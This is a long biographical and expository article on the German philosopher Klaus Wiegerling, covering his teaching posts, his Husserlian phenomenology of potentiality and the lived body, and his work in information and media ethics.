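# Klaus Wiegerling: Career and Work of a German Philosopher of Technology

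## Education, teaching posts and the move to Karlsruhe

Klaus Wiegerling, born in 1954 in Ludwigshafen am Rhein, is a German philosopher of media and technology. He started out in phenomenology, which Edmund Husserl founded as the study of how things appear to consciousness and gain their meaning there. Readers outside philosophy are more likely to know his later books *Medienethik* (1998), an early German textbook of media ethics, and *Philosophie intelligenter Welten* (2011), on surroundings whose sensors and computers register what people do and adapt to it. His name also appears in German research on Big Data from the second half of the 2010s, when he worked at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe. He joined the institute after about twenty-five years of teaching at colleges and universities, much of it course by course.

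### Mainz, Emden and Stuttgart

Wiegerling studied philosophy, comparative literature and folklore in Mainz and took his doctorate in 1983, according to *Klaus Wiegerling*, an EconBiz author page that draws on data from the German National Library. The page also lists him as head of the Literaturbüro Rheinland-Pfalz, a regional office in Mainz that promotes literature, in 1989. How long he ran the office is unknown. RelBib's *Wiegerling, Klaus 1954-*, a catalogue record for the study of religion, has the same biographical note word for word, so the two count as one source. Wiegerling (2013), in *Bibliographie (Philosophie/Wissenschaft)*, lists a study of Husserl under 1984 as his first book and *Die Erzählbarkeit der Welt* ("The Narratability of the World") under 1989.

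By then he had been teaching for several years. The earliest course in *Seminare und Vorlesungen*, Wiegerling's list of his courses up to the winter of 2013/14, took place in the summer of 1985 at the Fachhochschule Ostfriesland, a college of applied sciences in Emden. It dealt with the concept of the lifeworld, the everyday world taken for granted before any science describes it, and with the concept's use in social work. In the winter of 1986/87 he taught a course there on new technology and the way people live at home.

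Computers came into his work at about the same time. Wiegerling's *Vorträge Philosophie* records a talk in Emden in January 1986 on new technology and "the anthropological turn", and another in Eichstätt that July on ethical and anthropological problems of the computer age. A talk in June 1987 was titled "Über Engel und Computer" ("On Angels and Computers"), and he later taught a seminar of the same name for the University of Oldenburg's centre for continuing education, in Wolfsburg in 1988 and in Norden in 1990. The titles alone do not reveal his arguments, but he was speaking about computers within three years of his doctorate, long before anyone employed him to study them.

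In January 1990 Wiegerling gave a lecture on information technology and ethics at Stuttgart's college for librarians, later the Hochschule für Bibliotheks- und Informationswesen (HBI). He taught there regularly from the summer of 1991 and had given seventeen courses by the summer of 2000. Ten were on information ethics, the study of moral questions in producing, storing, sharing and using information. He also edited a book on the subject with the philosopher Rafael Capurro in 1995.

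Wiegerling began teaching at the University of Stuttgart in the summer of 1992 with an introduction to Husserl's lifeworld. His courses there were mostly on classic philosophers (Sartre, Wittgenstein, Cassirer, Dilthey, Rickert), but he taught an introduction to the philosophy of technology as early as 1993/94 and a course on philosophical problems of computer science with Oliver Siemoneit in the summer of 2004. He also did research in Stuttgart on Nexus, a project on computer systems that take account of their user's surroundings.

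The table lists the main places where he taught, with the first and last years given in his own list. That list ends in the winter of 2013/14, so he may have continued teaching past the later end dates.

| Place | Years | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Fachhochschule Ostfriesland, Emden | 1985–1987 | The lifeworld in social work; new technology in the home |
| HBI Stuttgart | 1991–2000 | Information ethics; texts by Flusser, Baudrillard and McLuhan |
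| University of Stuttgart | 1992–2012 | Husserl, Cassirer, Wittgenstein; philosophy of media; problems of computer science |
| University of Kaiserslautern | 1993–2014 | Media ethics; philosophy of culture; Plessner, Gehlen and Scheler on human nature |
| University of Landau | 2000–2013 | Cassirer, Simmel, Dilthey; media ethics |
| Fachhochschule Kaiserslautern (architecture) | 2004–2009 | History and sociology of media, for virtual design |
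| KIT Karlsruhe, ZAK (centre for cultural and general studies) | 2011–2013 | Intelligent worlds; anthropology and technology; media ethics |
| TU Darmstadt | 2011–2014 | Intelligent worlds; technical upgrading of the body; Aristotle's ethics |

Wiegerling held several of these posts at the same time. In the winter of 2011/12 he taught Max Scheler in Kaiserslautern, Arnold Gehlen in Stuttgart, anthropology and technology in Karlsruhe, and the philosophy of intelligent worlds in Darmstadt. In the following summer term he taught media ethics at three universities. He also repeated courses as he moved between universities. He taught "Philosophie intelligenter Welten" in Kaiserslautern and Stuttgart in the winter of 2009/10, before the book of that name came out in 2011, and later in Karlsruhe and Darmstadt. His shorter engagements included training days for schoolteachers in Speyer and a summer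 academy for students in South Tyrol.

English has no good term for the kind of academic career that has a timetable like that. Its stages are easiest to follow at Kaiserslautern.

### Kaiserslautern: from hired lecturer to professor without a chair

The University of Kaiserslautern, a technical university, had no chair of philosophy until 1 April 1995. The first holder was Wolfgang Neuser, who had a degree in physics and worked on natural philosophy and the philosophy of science. The post had a special focus on the natural sciences and technology, and the university wanted its holder to offer philosophy to students of every subject, cover business ethics and keep up a dialogue between disciplines. In TU Kaiserslautern's *Fachgebiet Philosophie mit besonderer Berücksichtigung der Philosophie der Naturwissenschaften und der Technik*, a report on the department's first ten years, Neuser's group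 counted around 4,000 students in its courses and over 200 publications and talks. The group had one professor and never more than three research assistants at a time.

The department held that scientific theories always come with norms of action, and that these norms help to settle what a theory counts as explaining. Philosophers at such a university should therefore take over only where a discipline's expertise starts to reach beyond its own field and its practitioners have to rethink their foundations. The department's examples were the experimental methods of biology, which had led to ethical questions, and new concepts of space, time or consciousness in physics and neuroscience. It also named technology assessment as a field where the link between theories and norms matters, about a decade before Wiegerling was working at one of that field's main institutes.

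Within this programme he worked on media ethics, one of four strands of the department's practical philosophy, alongside the foundations of ethics, the concept of the person and business ethics. He was the only researcher in that strand, and the 1998 textbook was its only listed publication. Colleagues shared some of his other interests. Anne Reichold, a research assistant in the department, published her dissertation, *Die vergessene Leiblichkeit* ("Forgotten Bodiliness"), in 2004, and he taught a course on the lived body and the physical body in the summer of 2005. He and Neuser gave a lecture course on the major works of the history of philosophy in 2002/03 and, a decade later, wrote a distance-learning text on media ethics and business ethics.

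TU Kaiserslautern dates Wiegerling's work for the department from the winter of 1997/98, whereas he lists courses at the university from the winter of 1993/94. The two dates are consistent because his six earlier courses were not taught for the department. Two of them, on the philosophy of mass communication in the summer of 1994 and on information ethics the following winter, predated the chair. The other four, including one on Hannah Arendt and one on Bergson and Husserl's philosophy of time, belonged to the Studium Integrale, a programme of general education outside the degree subjects. His first course listed under philosophy after the chair was created, on concepts of science in the twentieth century, was in the winter of 1997/98.

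From that winter until the summer of 2001 he was a Lehrbeauftragter, a lecturer hired to teach particular courses, usually one semester at a time, without a permanent post. RelBib's English page mistranslates the title as "associate professor", a much higher rank.

The next step was the habilitation, a qualification above the doctorate. A candidate normally submits a further thesis, or a set of publications of equal weight, then gives a lecture to the faculty and answers questions on it. Those who pass can receive the right to teach a subject independently and the title of Privatdozent. The title carries no salary. Holders often teach for little or nothing, partly because they must teach to keep the title and partly in the hope of a professorship elsewhere.

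TU Kaiserslautern lists Wiegerling's habilitation as the department's only one in ten years, alongside seven doctoral candidates, but gives neither its title nor its date. He stopped working as a Lehrbeauftragter in the summer of 2001 and gave his inaugural lecture at Kaiserslautern, "Zur Grundlegung einer Philosophie der Medien" ("Towards a Foundation for a Philosophy of Media"), on 22 January 2002. New Privatdozenten customarily give such a lecture soon after they qualify, so he probably completed his habilitation in 2001 or at the very start of 2002. Wiegerling also lists a talk at the university on 17 July 2001 on the philosophical concept of time, which may have been his habilitation lecture before the faculty, though he does not label it as one.

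The habilitation thesis remains unidentified. Wiegerling's own list of books has no entries between *Medienethik* in 1998 and a 2008 volume on the body, written with Joachim Küchenhoff, and he marks none of his books as a habilitation thesis. He may have submitted the textbook, a collection of articles or a manuscript that he never published. The only clue to the thesis's subject is the inaugural lecture, which suggests that it was broadly about media.

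His last known rank is außerplanmäßiger Professor ("professor outside the staffing plan"), abbreviated "apl. Prof." A university can give this title to a Privatdozent who has taught and published successfully for some years. The holder may use the title of professor, but the title alone brings neither a chair nor a salary. Wiegerling was still a Privatdozent in the department's report for 1995 to 2005 and had the new title by May 2013. The exact year is unknown. A list of his talks that ends in May 2011 is headed "Prof. Dr.", so he probably received the title by 2011, unless he changed the heading later.

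### Technology assessment and ITAS

Technology assessment is research that advises policymakers and the public on the consequences of technologies. Researchers try to identify a technology's possible effects, including unintended ones, while there is still time to shape it. They then set out options for parliaments, ministries and citizens, who make the decisions.

ITAS is the largest German institute for this work. It began as a systems analysis group at Karlsruhe's nuclear research centre, became an independent department in 1977 and took its present name in 1995. It now belongs to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT), formed in 2009 when the city's university and research centre merged. Since 1990 the Karlsruhe researchers have also run the Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag, the German parliament. Armin Grunwald has led the institute since 1999 and the parliamentary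 office since 2002, according to ITAS's short curriculum vitae, *Prof. Dr. Armin Grunwald*. He completed his habilitation in philosophy at Marburg in 1998 and has held a chair at KIT's Institute of Philosophy since 2007, so a philosopher who joined ITAS was not out of place.

The institute's news from autumn 2014 gives a fair picture of its staff's work. ITAS (2014) announced new researchers for a project on the final storage of nuclear waste, a doctoral project on waste treatment in the Brazilian city of Belo Horizonte, and another on whether people who spread visions of future technology bear responsibility for them. It also presented the second and last volume from a project, begun in 2008 with money from the federal research ministry, to identify questions that technology assessment should take up next. Staff had to find problems early, with help from specialists in many fields, and then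 rank them because there was never enough money to study them all. Ranking was difficult because no criterion makes it easy to compare a medical device with a way of storing electricity. The selected topics included service robots in care, food waste, smart power grids and the technical enhancement of human abilities.

In November 2014 the institute opened technik.kontrovers, a series of quarterly evenings for the public at which its researchers gave short opposing statements instead of a lecture and invited the audience to argue. The first evening was about the merging of human and machine, particularly technology that moves onto and into the body. Wiegerling had been lecturing on that theme for years, including a talk on "digital bodies" in November 2010 at a KIT workshop on computer technology and the culture of dying.

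The date he joined ITAS is unknown. His ties to Karlsruhe grew gradually through a symposium on the internet in 2004, a talk on the body at the university in 2009, and the courses at the ZAK from 2011. By May 2013 he had also written the article on ubiquitous computing (computing built into everyday objects) for a handbook of the ethics of technology that Grunwald edited. He was not among the new colleagues the institute introduced in November 2014. The first dated sign of a post there is from May 2016, when Nerurkar, Wadephul and Wiegerling (2016) gave ITAS as their shared address in *Ethics of Big Data*, their introduction to a journal issue.

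Wiegerling worked on the ethics of Big Data at ITAS, but his formal position there, and whether it was ever permanent, are unknown. The slides of ABIDA, a government-funded project on the social consequences of Big Data that ran from March 2015 to February 2019, list his name and ITAS beside the working group on ethics. ITAS's *Assessing Big Data (ABIDA)* leaves him out of the project team, though it includes Siemoneit, his fellow teacher from Stuttgart. The project's book, *Big Data und Gesellschaft* (Kolany-Raiser, Heil and colleagues, 2018), confirms that he contributed, as it opens with a chapter on ethics by Wiegerling, Michael Nerurkar and Christian Wadephul.

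The same three men published another book in February 2020. The author note to Wiegerling, Nerurkar and Wadephul (2020), in *Datafizierung und Big Data*, still lists Wiegerling at ITAS, while Nerurkar had by then moved to KIT's Institute of Philosophy. Germans born in 1954 reached the standard pension age at 65 years and eight months, so Wiegerling reached it in 2019 or 2020. He may well have retired around then, but the date and his present status at Karlsruhe or Kaiserslautern are unknown.

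## Phenomenological training: Husserl, the lifeworld and the lived body

Wiegerling's first book, *Husserls Begriff der Potentialität* ("Husserl's Concept of Potentiality", 1984), is about a technical term that can be explained using an ordinary house as an example.

### A house seen from the front

Someone standing in the street sees only the front of a house, but she takes herself to be looking at a whole house, with a back, rooms and probably a cellar. She does not infer this from the façade. If she walked round and found only wooden props, as on a film set, she would be startled because she had expected the rest of the house.

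Husserl calls the basic feature of this experience intentionality. Consciousness is always consciousness of something, and it presents that thing as something, here as a house and not as a patch of plaster. (The word has nothing to do with intentions in the everyday sense.) The horizon is everything the viewer takes to be there along with the visible front but does not see. It includes hidden parts of the house, such as the back wall, and its surroundings, such as the garden and the town. Potentialities are the further experiences that this horizon makes available. She could walk round the house or look in at a window, and she already half expects what she would find.

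Potentiality in this sense is narrower than logical possibility. The back of the house could be solid gold, but nothing about the front suggests it. In the *Cartesian Meditations* Husserl calls horizons "predelineated potentialities". The front view leaves the colour of the back wall open, but the viewer takes for granted that there is a wall and that it has some colour. Walking round the house fills in this expectation or, on the film set, cancels it. All this depends on her being able to move, so the body has a part in even the simplest perception.

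According to its subtitle, the book is an inquiry into the meaning and limits of transcendental phenomenology as a universal method. "Transcendental" means that the phenomenologist sets aside the question of whether an object, such as a house, exists and studies how experience comes to present it as existing. Husserl called the method universal because he thought it worked for objects of every kind, including numbers and other people.

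Potentiality is a good test of that claim. If every experience points to further ones, a phenomenologist can work out what an object means by following the pointers, for example by walking around a house to see its back. But the pointers never run out, so no description is ever complete, and some lead to experiences she cannot have, such as another person's toothache. The subtitle suggests that Wiegerling was looking for the method's limits, but not that he found them in this incompleteness or in the inaccessibility of other people's experiences.

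The book is probably his dissertation. It came out the year after his doctorate, and German universities require doctoral candidates to publish their theses, which often takes about that long. However, neither RelBib nor Wiegerling's own list of publications labels it a dissertation.

### The lifeworld and the perception of value

Husserl developed the idea of the lifeworld most fully in a late work, *The Crisis of European Sciences* (1936). A physicist describes a house by its mass, dimensions and materials. Husserl argued that this description cannot replace the house as we know it in everyday life, because the physicist also lives in the everyday world. She has to see the instrument, trust the table it stands on and read the dial. Science grows out of the lifeworld, and scientists are mistaken when they treat their formulas as the only reality. Wiegerling lectured on the book in Stuttgart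 in 1994 and 2002.

Wiegerling first put the idea of the lifeworld to practical use in the winter of 1984/85, when he gave six lectures in Emden on the lifeworld as an epistemological problem of social work. One dealt with Husserl, another with the basic problems of psychiatry, and a third with a case study of a mentally ill person's lifeworld. Only the titles are known, but the subject would matter to social workers because a case file may list a client's address, income and diagnosis and still leave out that he experiences the stairwell as a place where the neighbours lie in wait for him. A social worker who does not know this may misunderstand why he misses appointments.

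The last lecture was about *Wertnehmung*, a word modelled on *Wahrnehmung*, the ordinary German word for perception. The English version of Wiegerling's 1987 essay translates it as "value-acquiring", though "perceiving as valuable" is closer in meaning. Suppose a walker comes to a footbridge with a cracked plank. The bridge looks dangerous to her, and she slows down before she judges that it is dangerous. The judgement may follow, and it may correct her first impression if she sees a loaded cart cross safely. According to the phenomenologist John Drummond, things appear from the start as useful or useless, safe or dangerous, and one experience takes in both the value and the properties it rests on, so the walker sees the crack and the danger together.

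Other philosophers explain such cases differently. Vendrell Ferran (2021), in *Feeling as Consciousness of Value*, gives examples such as hearing the rudeness of an offensive comment, and names judgement and emotion among the usual explanations. Judgement does not easily explain why a glass floor high above a street looks dangerous even to visitors who know that it is safe. If the explanation is emotion, it is hard to explain how a person can recognise a friend's success as a fine thing and feel nothing. Early phenomenologists, including Max Scheler, noticed such cases and distinguished feeling a value from responding to it emotionally. The perceptual view also has a problem, because people with different upbringings hear rudeness in different remarks and cannot check who is right in the way they could check what a house looks like by walking round it.

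In the abstract of *Value-Acquiring (Wertnehmung) and Meaning-Bestowal (Sinnzueignung)*, Wiegerling (1987) complains that philosophers have often pointed out how fundamental value-acquiring is but have hardly tried to discuss its "constitutive significance" systematically. In phenomenology, "constitutive" implies that value helps to make a thing what it is for the person perceiving it. A footbridge, for example, would hardly appear as a bridge to someone who saw no point in crossing. The abstract does not give his solution, and the subtitle describes the essay only as "an exposition of the problem".

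The essay began as a talk at a 1985 phenomenology congress in Frankfurt, whose papers appeared as *Morality within the life- and social world* (1987). The volume also contains Wiegerling's six-page report, *Moral in der Lebenswelt* ("Morality in the Lifeworld"). He had spoken on freedom and value-acquiring in Eichstätt in June 1984, so his interest in the subject dates from within about a year of his doctorate.

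Wiegerling had already used the title of his 1989 book, *Die Erzählbarkeit der Welt* ("The Narratability of the World"), for the first Emden lecture and for a talk at an adult education centre in November 1984. He was therefore thinking about narration together with the lifeworld and mental illness, which suggests what the idea may add to Husserl. A person can explore a house by walking round it, but to make sense of a life she has to tell it, putting some events before others and connecting them. A patient who can no longer say how one day led to the next has lost an order that other people take for granted. This interpretation is based on the title and its setting, and it is not known whether the book kept to the lecture's theme.

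### Leib and Körper

German has two words for the body. *Leib* is the lived body, as a person experiences it from within. She perceives from where it is, acts with it, and feels warmth and pain in it. *Körper* is the physical body, an object that anyone can weigh, scan or operate on, and that a doctor may know more about than its owner does. Both words refer to the same body, experienced in two ways. Husserl gives the example of a person touching her left hand with her right. At first she feels the left hand as a cool, smooth object, but when she shifts her attention, she feels the touch in the left hand itself.

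Fuchs (2015), in *Körper haben oder Leib sein*, takes up the philosopher Helmuth Plessner's formula that people *are* their lived body (*Leib*) and *have* a physical one (*Körper*). Everyday experience shifts between the two. A runner, for example, pays no attention to her ankle until she twists it. Angehrn notes in *Körper Leib Fleisch* that the distinction is easier to state in German than in French, which has no matching pair of words.

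Wiegerling wrote *Leib und Körper* (2008) with the psychiatrist and psychoanalyst Joachim Küchenhoff, for a series in which philosophers and psychologists exchange views. The 159-page book reached clinicians, since *Psyche*, a journal of psychoanalysis, published a review of it (Warsitz, 2012, *Küchenhoff, Joachim & Wiegerling, Klaus*). The title names the distinction but does not show how they applied it to particular cases.

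An artificial leg is a hard case for the distinction between the lived body (*Leib*) and the body as a physical thing. At first the wearer experiences the leg as a heavy object attached to her. After some months she may stop noticing it and feel the gravel through it, much as a blind person feels the kerb through a cane. The leg is then part of the lived body in the sense that she acts and perceives by means of it, but she still feels no pain if someone drives a nail into it. A phantom limb is the reverse case, because the patient feels pain in a leg that is no longer there. The definition of *Leib* therefore contains two conditions, being a means of experience and being a place of feeling, which normally occur together but can occur separately. The distinction still holds as long as it is not used to sort material parts into two classes.

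Fuchs argues that illness, particularly mental disorder, makes the body's resistance and vulnerability more noticeable, and uses hypochondria and anorexia as examples. The hypochondriac examines his own body as a suspicious object, but he does so because of what he feels in it. An early tumour may cause no sensation, so a patient may wrongly believe he is well when a scan shows the disease. Experience of the lived body therefore does not generally override physical findings, but it matters for understanding what the illness is like for the person who has it.

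Wiegerling's list of publications also includes an essay, then forthcoming, on "secondary" *Leiblichkeit* (lived bodiliness), a term he connected with technically equipped bodies.

### Cassirer and the body as the first medium

Ernst Cassirer (1874–1945) was a philosopher of culture who held that people always meet the world in a form the mind has helped to make. He called language, myth, art and science symbolic forms, and thought each orders the world differently. In a symbolic form, the mind ties a meaning to a concrete sensory sign, such as a sound or a mark on paper. *Morphologie der medialen Formen* (2024) quotes a passage from 1921/22 in which Cassirer insists that these forms start from sensory material and stay within it.

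Wiegerling was lecturing on Cassirer by 1997 and taught a seminar on Cassirer's view of human beings in Kaiserslautern in 1999. His main essay on the subject is "Leib als symbolische Form und Ursprung von Medialität" ("The Lived Body as Symbolic Form and Origin of Mediality", 2008). Mediality is the way a medium shapes what people can perceive, think or do through it. The title gives his thesis but not his argument, which probably draws on Cassirer's theory.

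If a symbolic form joins meaning to something sensory, the lived body does this before any word or picture. A small child sees anger in a face without inferring it from the movement of muscles. In the third volume of *The Philosophy of Symbolic Forms* (1929), Cassirer took the relation of body and soul as the model of a purely symbolic relation, one that cannot be recast as cause and effect. The body also limits and directs experience as a medium does, because people see forwards, reach about an arm's length and get tired. On this argument, mediality is older than any device, and other media build on the body, since a letter needs a hand and an eye and a telephone call needs a voice.

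The title describes the lived body as both a symbolic form and the origin of mediality, which are hard to reconcile. Cassirer placed the perception of expression, such as seeing anger in a face, beneath language and myth, and did not count it as a symbolic form in the full sense. As the origin of mediality, the lived body seems to belong in that lower layer, but as a symbolic form it would stand beside language and need an origin of its own. One way to resolve this is to say that people also learn how to use their bodies, through greetings, dances and table manners, so the lived body can come before other media and still be shaped by culture. When Wiegerling gave the paper at a Cassirer conference in Eichstätt in November 2006, he called the lived body the *Urphänomen* of mediality, a primal phenomenon that nothing further explains. In print he called it the *Ursprung*, or origin, which may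 reflect a change of mind or only of wording.

He also applied the concept of mediality to Husserl. A 2004 essay deals with Husserl's idea of how philosophy begins and with the mediality of thinking. Husserl wanted a beginning without presuppositions, which is difficult if all thinking already takes place in a language. In 2011 Wiegerling and Wolfgang Lenski edited *Wissenschaft und Natur* ("Science and Nature"), a collection on the present relevance of the history of philosophy. Wiegerling contributed "Intentionalität und Medialität", whose subtitle means "a search for traces".

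Only the titles of these two essays are available, but the example of the house shows why the pairing makes sense. A photograph of the house also presents a building with a back. The viewer means the same object, but the photograph has changed her potentialities, because she cannot walk round the house and can only turn the print over.

### What first-person experience leaves out

Phenomenology is least useful for things that nobody experiences. If a bank's software lowers an applicant's credit score, he experiences a refusal, perhaps as an insult. A phenomenologist can describe that experience but cannot tell from it which data counted against him, who set the threshold, or whether his neighbours fared the same. Writers on the lived body have been working on its social side. Puchta (2022), in *Bosch, Aida/Fischer, Joachim/Gugutzer, Robert*, reviews a volume on body, lived body and sociality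 that brings Plessner together with Hermann Schmitz, the founder of a "New Phenomenology". Wiegerling seems to have had doubts about Schmitz's school, since he titled a 2004 comment "Was ist phänomenologisch an der Neuen Phänomenologie?" ("What Is Phenomenological about the New Phenomenology?").

The idea of mediality is a partial reply. A system can change a person's experience without appearing in it, by changing what the person is able to see or do next. The flat that the applicant could have bought is no longer within his horizon, whether or not he knows why. Wiegerling did apply the idea to large structures, in two essays from 2008 on the "medial disposition" of culture and of the economy. The second traces a path from the household to "anonymous" forms of community.

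Still, connecting the refusal with the software requires knowing how the software works, and a description of experience can't provide that knowledge. Wiegerling seems to have accepted this, since in 2006 he co-authored two technical reports from the Nexus project in Stuttgart, one on the consistency of its data and the other on modelling mobility.

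## Information ethics and media ethics

In the 1990s, while teaching future librarians in Stuttgart, Wiegerling began writing about information ethics and media ethics, two overlapping disciplines.

### A loan record and a photograph

Suppose an employer suspects that a worker is ill and asks a public library which books she has borrowed. Whether the librarian may tell him is a question for information ethics, since it concerns who may store and pass on information, and nothing is being published. In *Informationsethik*, Capurro, Brellochs and Wiegerling (1995) reprint several professional codes that bear on the case. The American Library Association's code of 1981 requires librarians to keep private what each user consults or borrows, so the librarian must refuse. A European code for information brokers, who search for information for paying clients, also demands confidentiality, but makes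 an exception where the law requires disclosure. The librarians' code has no such exception, so the two codes conflict if the request for the loan record comes from a court instead of the employer.

Media ethics studies moral questions that arise when people act and communicate through media. Wiegerling wrote about one such question in a 2009 essay on "the dilemma of showing HIV/AIDS". For example, publishing a photograph of a man dying of AIDS might make newspaper readers face an illness they prefer to ignore, but it would also expose a man who can no longer object. Hammwöhner (2006), in *Anmerkungen zur Grundlegung der Informationsethik*, ties the field to the public sphere and so to the mass media. His examples include violence on television and the independence of reporters.

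The border between information ethics and media ethics is less clear than these cases suggest. According to Hammwöhner, Wiegerling regarded media ethics as a branch of a more general information ethics. Hammwöhner also prefers the wider field, but he excludes entertainment from it. Violence in a crime series would then belong to media ethics but not to information ethics, so media ethics could not be a branch of information ethics. Wiegerling could avoid this problem by counting everything a medium carries as information. In his own teaching and writing, he did not follow either scheme strictly. His Stuttgart courses on the media theorists Vilém Flusser and Marshall McLuhan were headed "texts on information ethics", and his textbook of media ethics has a chapter on documentation, where the librarian's case would fit.

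### The 1995 reader

Rafael Capurro, a philosopher and information scientist born in Montevideo in 1945, became a professor at the Stuttgart librarians' college in 1986 and its ethics officer in 1990. Wiegerling reviewed one of his books in 1988. Andreas Brellochs, the third editor of *Informationsethik*, worked in industry and commerce before his studies and received his diploma in documentation from the college the year the book came out.

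Nine of the fourteen chapters are by scholars who worked in the United States or Canada, so the book gave German students access to a North American debate about the ethics of librarianship. Some of the chapters were older than the book. Capurro's chapter, *Moral Issues in Information Science* (1985), was first published as a report in Stockholm, and the opening chapter, by the Düsseldorf philosopher Norbert Henrichs, dates from 1990.

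Henrichs complained that information scientists treated the consequences of their work as political, economic, legal or merely technical questions. He thought it was too early to draw up moral rules, because nobody yet knew how deeply information systems were changing human life and communication. He was particularly worried about power. Those he expected to hold it included chip manufacturers, the market leaders who decide which systems are compatible, and the maintenance technicians needed to get systems working again after a breakdown.

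In the next chapter, "Medium und Verhalten" ("Medium and Behaviour"), Wiegerling takes up the question that Henrichs left open. He argues that the carrier of information influences both how people handle the information and how they behave.

A medical file illustrates the two effects. When the file is on paper in a cabinet, a doctor reads one patient's notes at a time, and a thief has to get into the room. In a database, anyone with access can find every patient with a certain diagnosis and copy the list in seconds. The database lets people do different things with the same entries, and it may also change how they behave. A patient who knows about it may not mention how much he drinks, and the doctor may write more guarded notes.

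The duty to keep a patient's secrets is the same whether the records are in a cabinet or a database, but locking the cabinet no longer fulfils it once they are in a database. A thesis about carriers therefore matters to ethics. The patient's privacy still depends on how people design and run the system, since a database can also record everyone who opens a file, which a cabinet cannot do. Wiegerling called the relation *Einfluß* (influence), a word that does not imply that the carrier settles the outcome.

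### The textbook of 1998

Wiegerling (1998) built *Medienethik* around the same thesis, now put as a question: how does the medium influence human behaviour? He calls this the basic question of media ethics. It is an unusual one for a branch of ethics, because one can answer it without saying what anyone ought to do. The 250-page book appeared in Sammlung Metzler, a series of compact textbooks. Its first part covers what media ethics is, what a medium is, what media transport, and how a person's idea of reality affects action in a world that media help to form. The second part presents other thinkers' answers to the basic question.

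According to TU Kaiserslautern, the book's historical range runs from Plato to the theory of hypermedia, meaning texts, images and sounds joined by links. Plato is a natural start because his *Phaedrus* already links a medium to behaviour. In it, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who rejects the invention of writing because people will trust the marks and stop exercising their memories. But Wiegerling spends only about nine pages on the period from antiquity to the twentieth century and more than ninety on recent theory, so the book is mainly a guide to modern thinking about media.

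Wiegerling begins the modern part with philosophers, among them Ernst Cassirer and Hannah Arendt, then organizes the rest largely by medium. The chapter on writing includes Jacques Derrida and Flusser, and the one on images includes the film-maker Sergei Eisenstein. Under mass media he groups Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno, who thought industrially produced culture trained its audience to conform, with Jürgen Habermas, who was interested in the conditions under which citizens can argue in public as equals. He places Capurro and McLuhan, who held that a medium's form matters more than its content, under hypermedia. Few of these thinkers were writing media ethics, but Wiegerling brought them into the field by reading them as answers to his question.

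The third part covers seven fields of practice.

| Field | Range of questions | Approximate pages |
|---|---|---|
| Journalism | From the duty to inform to infotainment and the "virtue of omission" | 14 |
| Law | From freedom of information to copyright and manners on the internet | 9 |
| Information and documentation | From selecting material to data security and data transfer | 15 |
| Science | Uses and dangers of media in research and technology | 11 |
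| Media education | How to handle carriers of information | 10 |
| Art | Between aestheticisation and a loss of orientation | 9 |
| Information society | The networked person, media ecology and "total communication" | 12 |

The book gives slightly more space to documentation than to journalism, which usually dominates media ethics. This is probably because Wiegerling worked with future librarians. The book ends with three pages on what a "medial human being" is.

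### Describing problems and solving them

TU Kaiserslautern summarizes the approach by saying that media ethics describes and explains new ethical problems rather than founding a new ethics. The argument is that philosophers already have principles, such as not deceiving or harming people. A new medium changes the situation in which people act, including what they can find out, whom they can reach and what they can hide. When people go wrong, it is usually because they have misunderstood the situation, like the doctor who thinks a lock still protects his files. They need a better description of the situation so that they can apply the existing principles to it.

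This comes close to what Filipović (2015), in *Angewandte Ethik*, calls the top-down model of applied ethics, in which philosophers justify a general principle and then apply it to particular situations, though Wiegerling worked mostly on the situations.

The obvious objection is that people cannot learn what to do from description alone. Eggers (2021), in *Medienethik*, complains that writers on media ethics hardly ever answer concrete moral questions and seldom offer theories that could. He is criticising the field and not Wiegerling in particular, but the complaint fits a discipline that describes and explains. The editor with the photograph may learn a great deal about how pictures affect viewers and still not know whether to print it. She would decide worse without that knowledge, but even with it she has to weigh the dying man's dignity against the good the picture may do. Wiegerling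 himself did not keep strictly to description, since a duty to inform and a virtue of omission are both norms, and they conflict in her case.

Rainer Leschke, a media scholar in Siegen, attacked the field for a different reason. According to Hammwöhner, Leschke's 2001 introduction to media ethics criticises work that has too little theory and ends up justifying whatever media companies already do. Leschke concluded that attempts to derive norms from ethical theories fail, and that media ethics should study how systems of norms arise from historical situations and relations of power. This approach would help an editor even less than Wiegerling's. In *Ethische Probleme des Mediendiskurses* (2010), Leschke observes that ethical talk now accompanies almost every dispute in the media.

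In his later essays, Wiegerling questioned the formula from within. In 2002 he presented media ethics as a theory of symbols in a contribution to *Netzethik*, a volume on the foundations of internet ethics edited by Hausmanninger and Capurro (2002) as the first in a series from the International Center for Information Ethics. The subtitle refers to acting in an age of virtual "world-making", a term that also appears in the German title of Nelson Goodman's *Ways of Worldmaking*, which Wiegerling taught at Kaiserslautern and Stuttgart the following winter. Goodman argued that people make worlds out of symbols, for instance by ordering, emphasising and leaving things out.

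Two news bulletins could report the same ten true facts about a town, but one could open with four minutes on a burglary and the other mention it briefly at the end. Viewers of the first may conclude that the town is dangerous, although nobody has lied to them. A rule against lying does not cover this case, but a theory of how order and emphasis carry meaning can explain it. However, people condemned misleading others with true statements long before television, so the symbol theory has so far improved the description of such cases without changing the old principles.

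In 2008 Wiegerling went further in "Medienethik als Medienphilosophie" ("Media Ethics as Philosophy of Media"), a chapter in a Reclam textbook of practical philosophy. His concept of mediality implies that a medium shapes what people can perceive. If so, an ethical mistake may begin before anyone applies a principle. For example, an officer watching a truck through an infrared camera accepts that he must not attack civilians. The screen shows four warm figures but not whether they are holding rifles or spades. He may describe what he sees carefully, apply the right principle and still kill four farm workers.

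Traditional ethics does cover this case, since it requires the officer to make sure. But he can do so only if he knows what the camera leaves out, so knowing the medium is part of his duty, and description can no longer simply come before judgement. He still needs no new moral principle. Media also cannot shape perception completely, because the officer can ask someone on the ground, and because nobody could otherwise notice their influence, including a philosopher who writes about it.

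The formula is weaker where a medium makes the concepts behind people's principles unclear. The principle "Respect people's privacy" gives no guidance until someone has defined privacy for a person who lives among cameras. Hammwöhner and Wolff, in *Gesellschaftliche und interdisziplinäre Aspekte der Informatik*, hold that applied ethics includes reflecting on basic concepts and, if necessary, reassessing them. On that view, Wiegerling was right that media ethics needs no new principles, but it must do more than apply the existing ones.

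### Privacy beneath the media

Wiegerling attempted his own account of privacy in a course for film students in Mainz in the summer of 2001 and in an essay published in two collections in 2002. One of the collections was about the television programme *Big Brother*, in which volunteers lived in a house full of cameras. He called privacy a "submedial" area, beneath the media and out of their reach, and wrote of the media's "totalitarian claim", apparently meaning a claim to every part of life.

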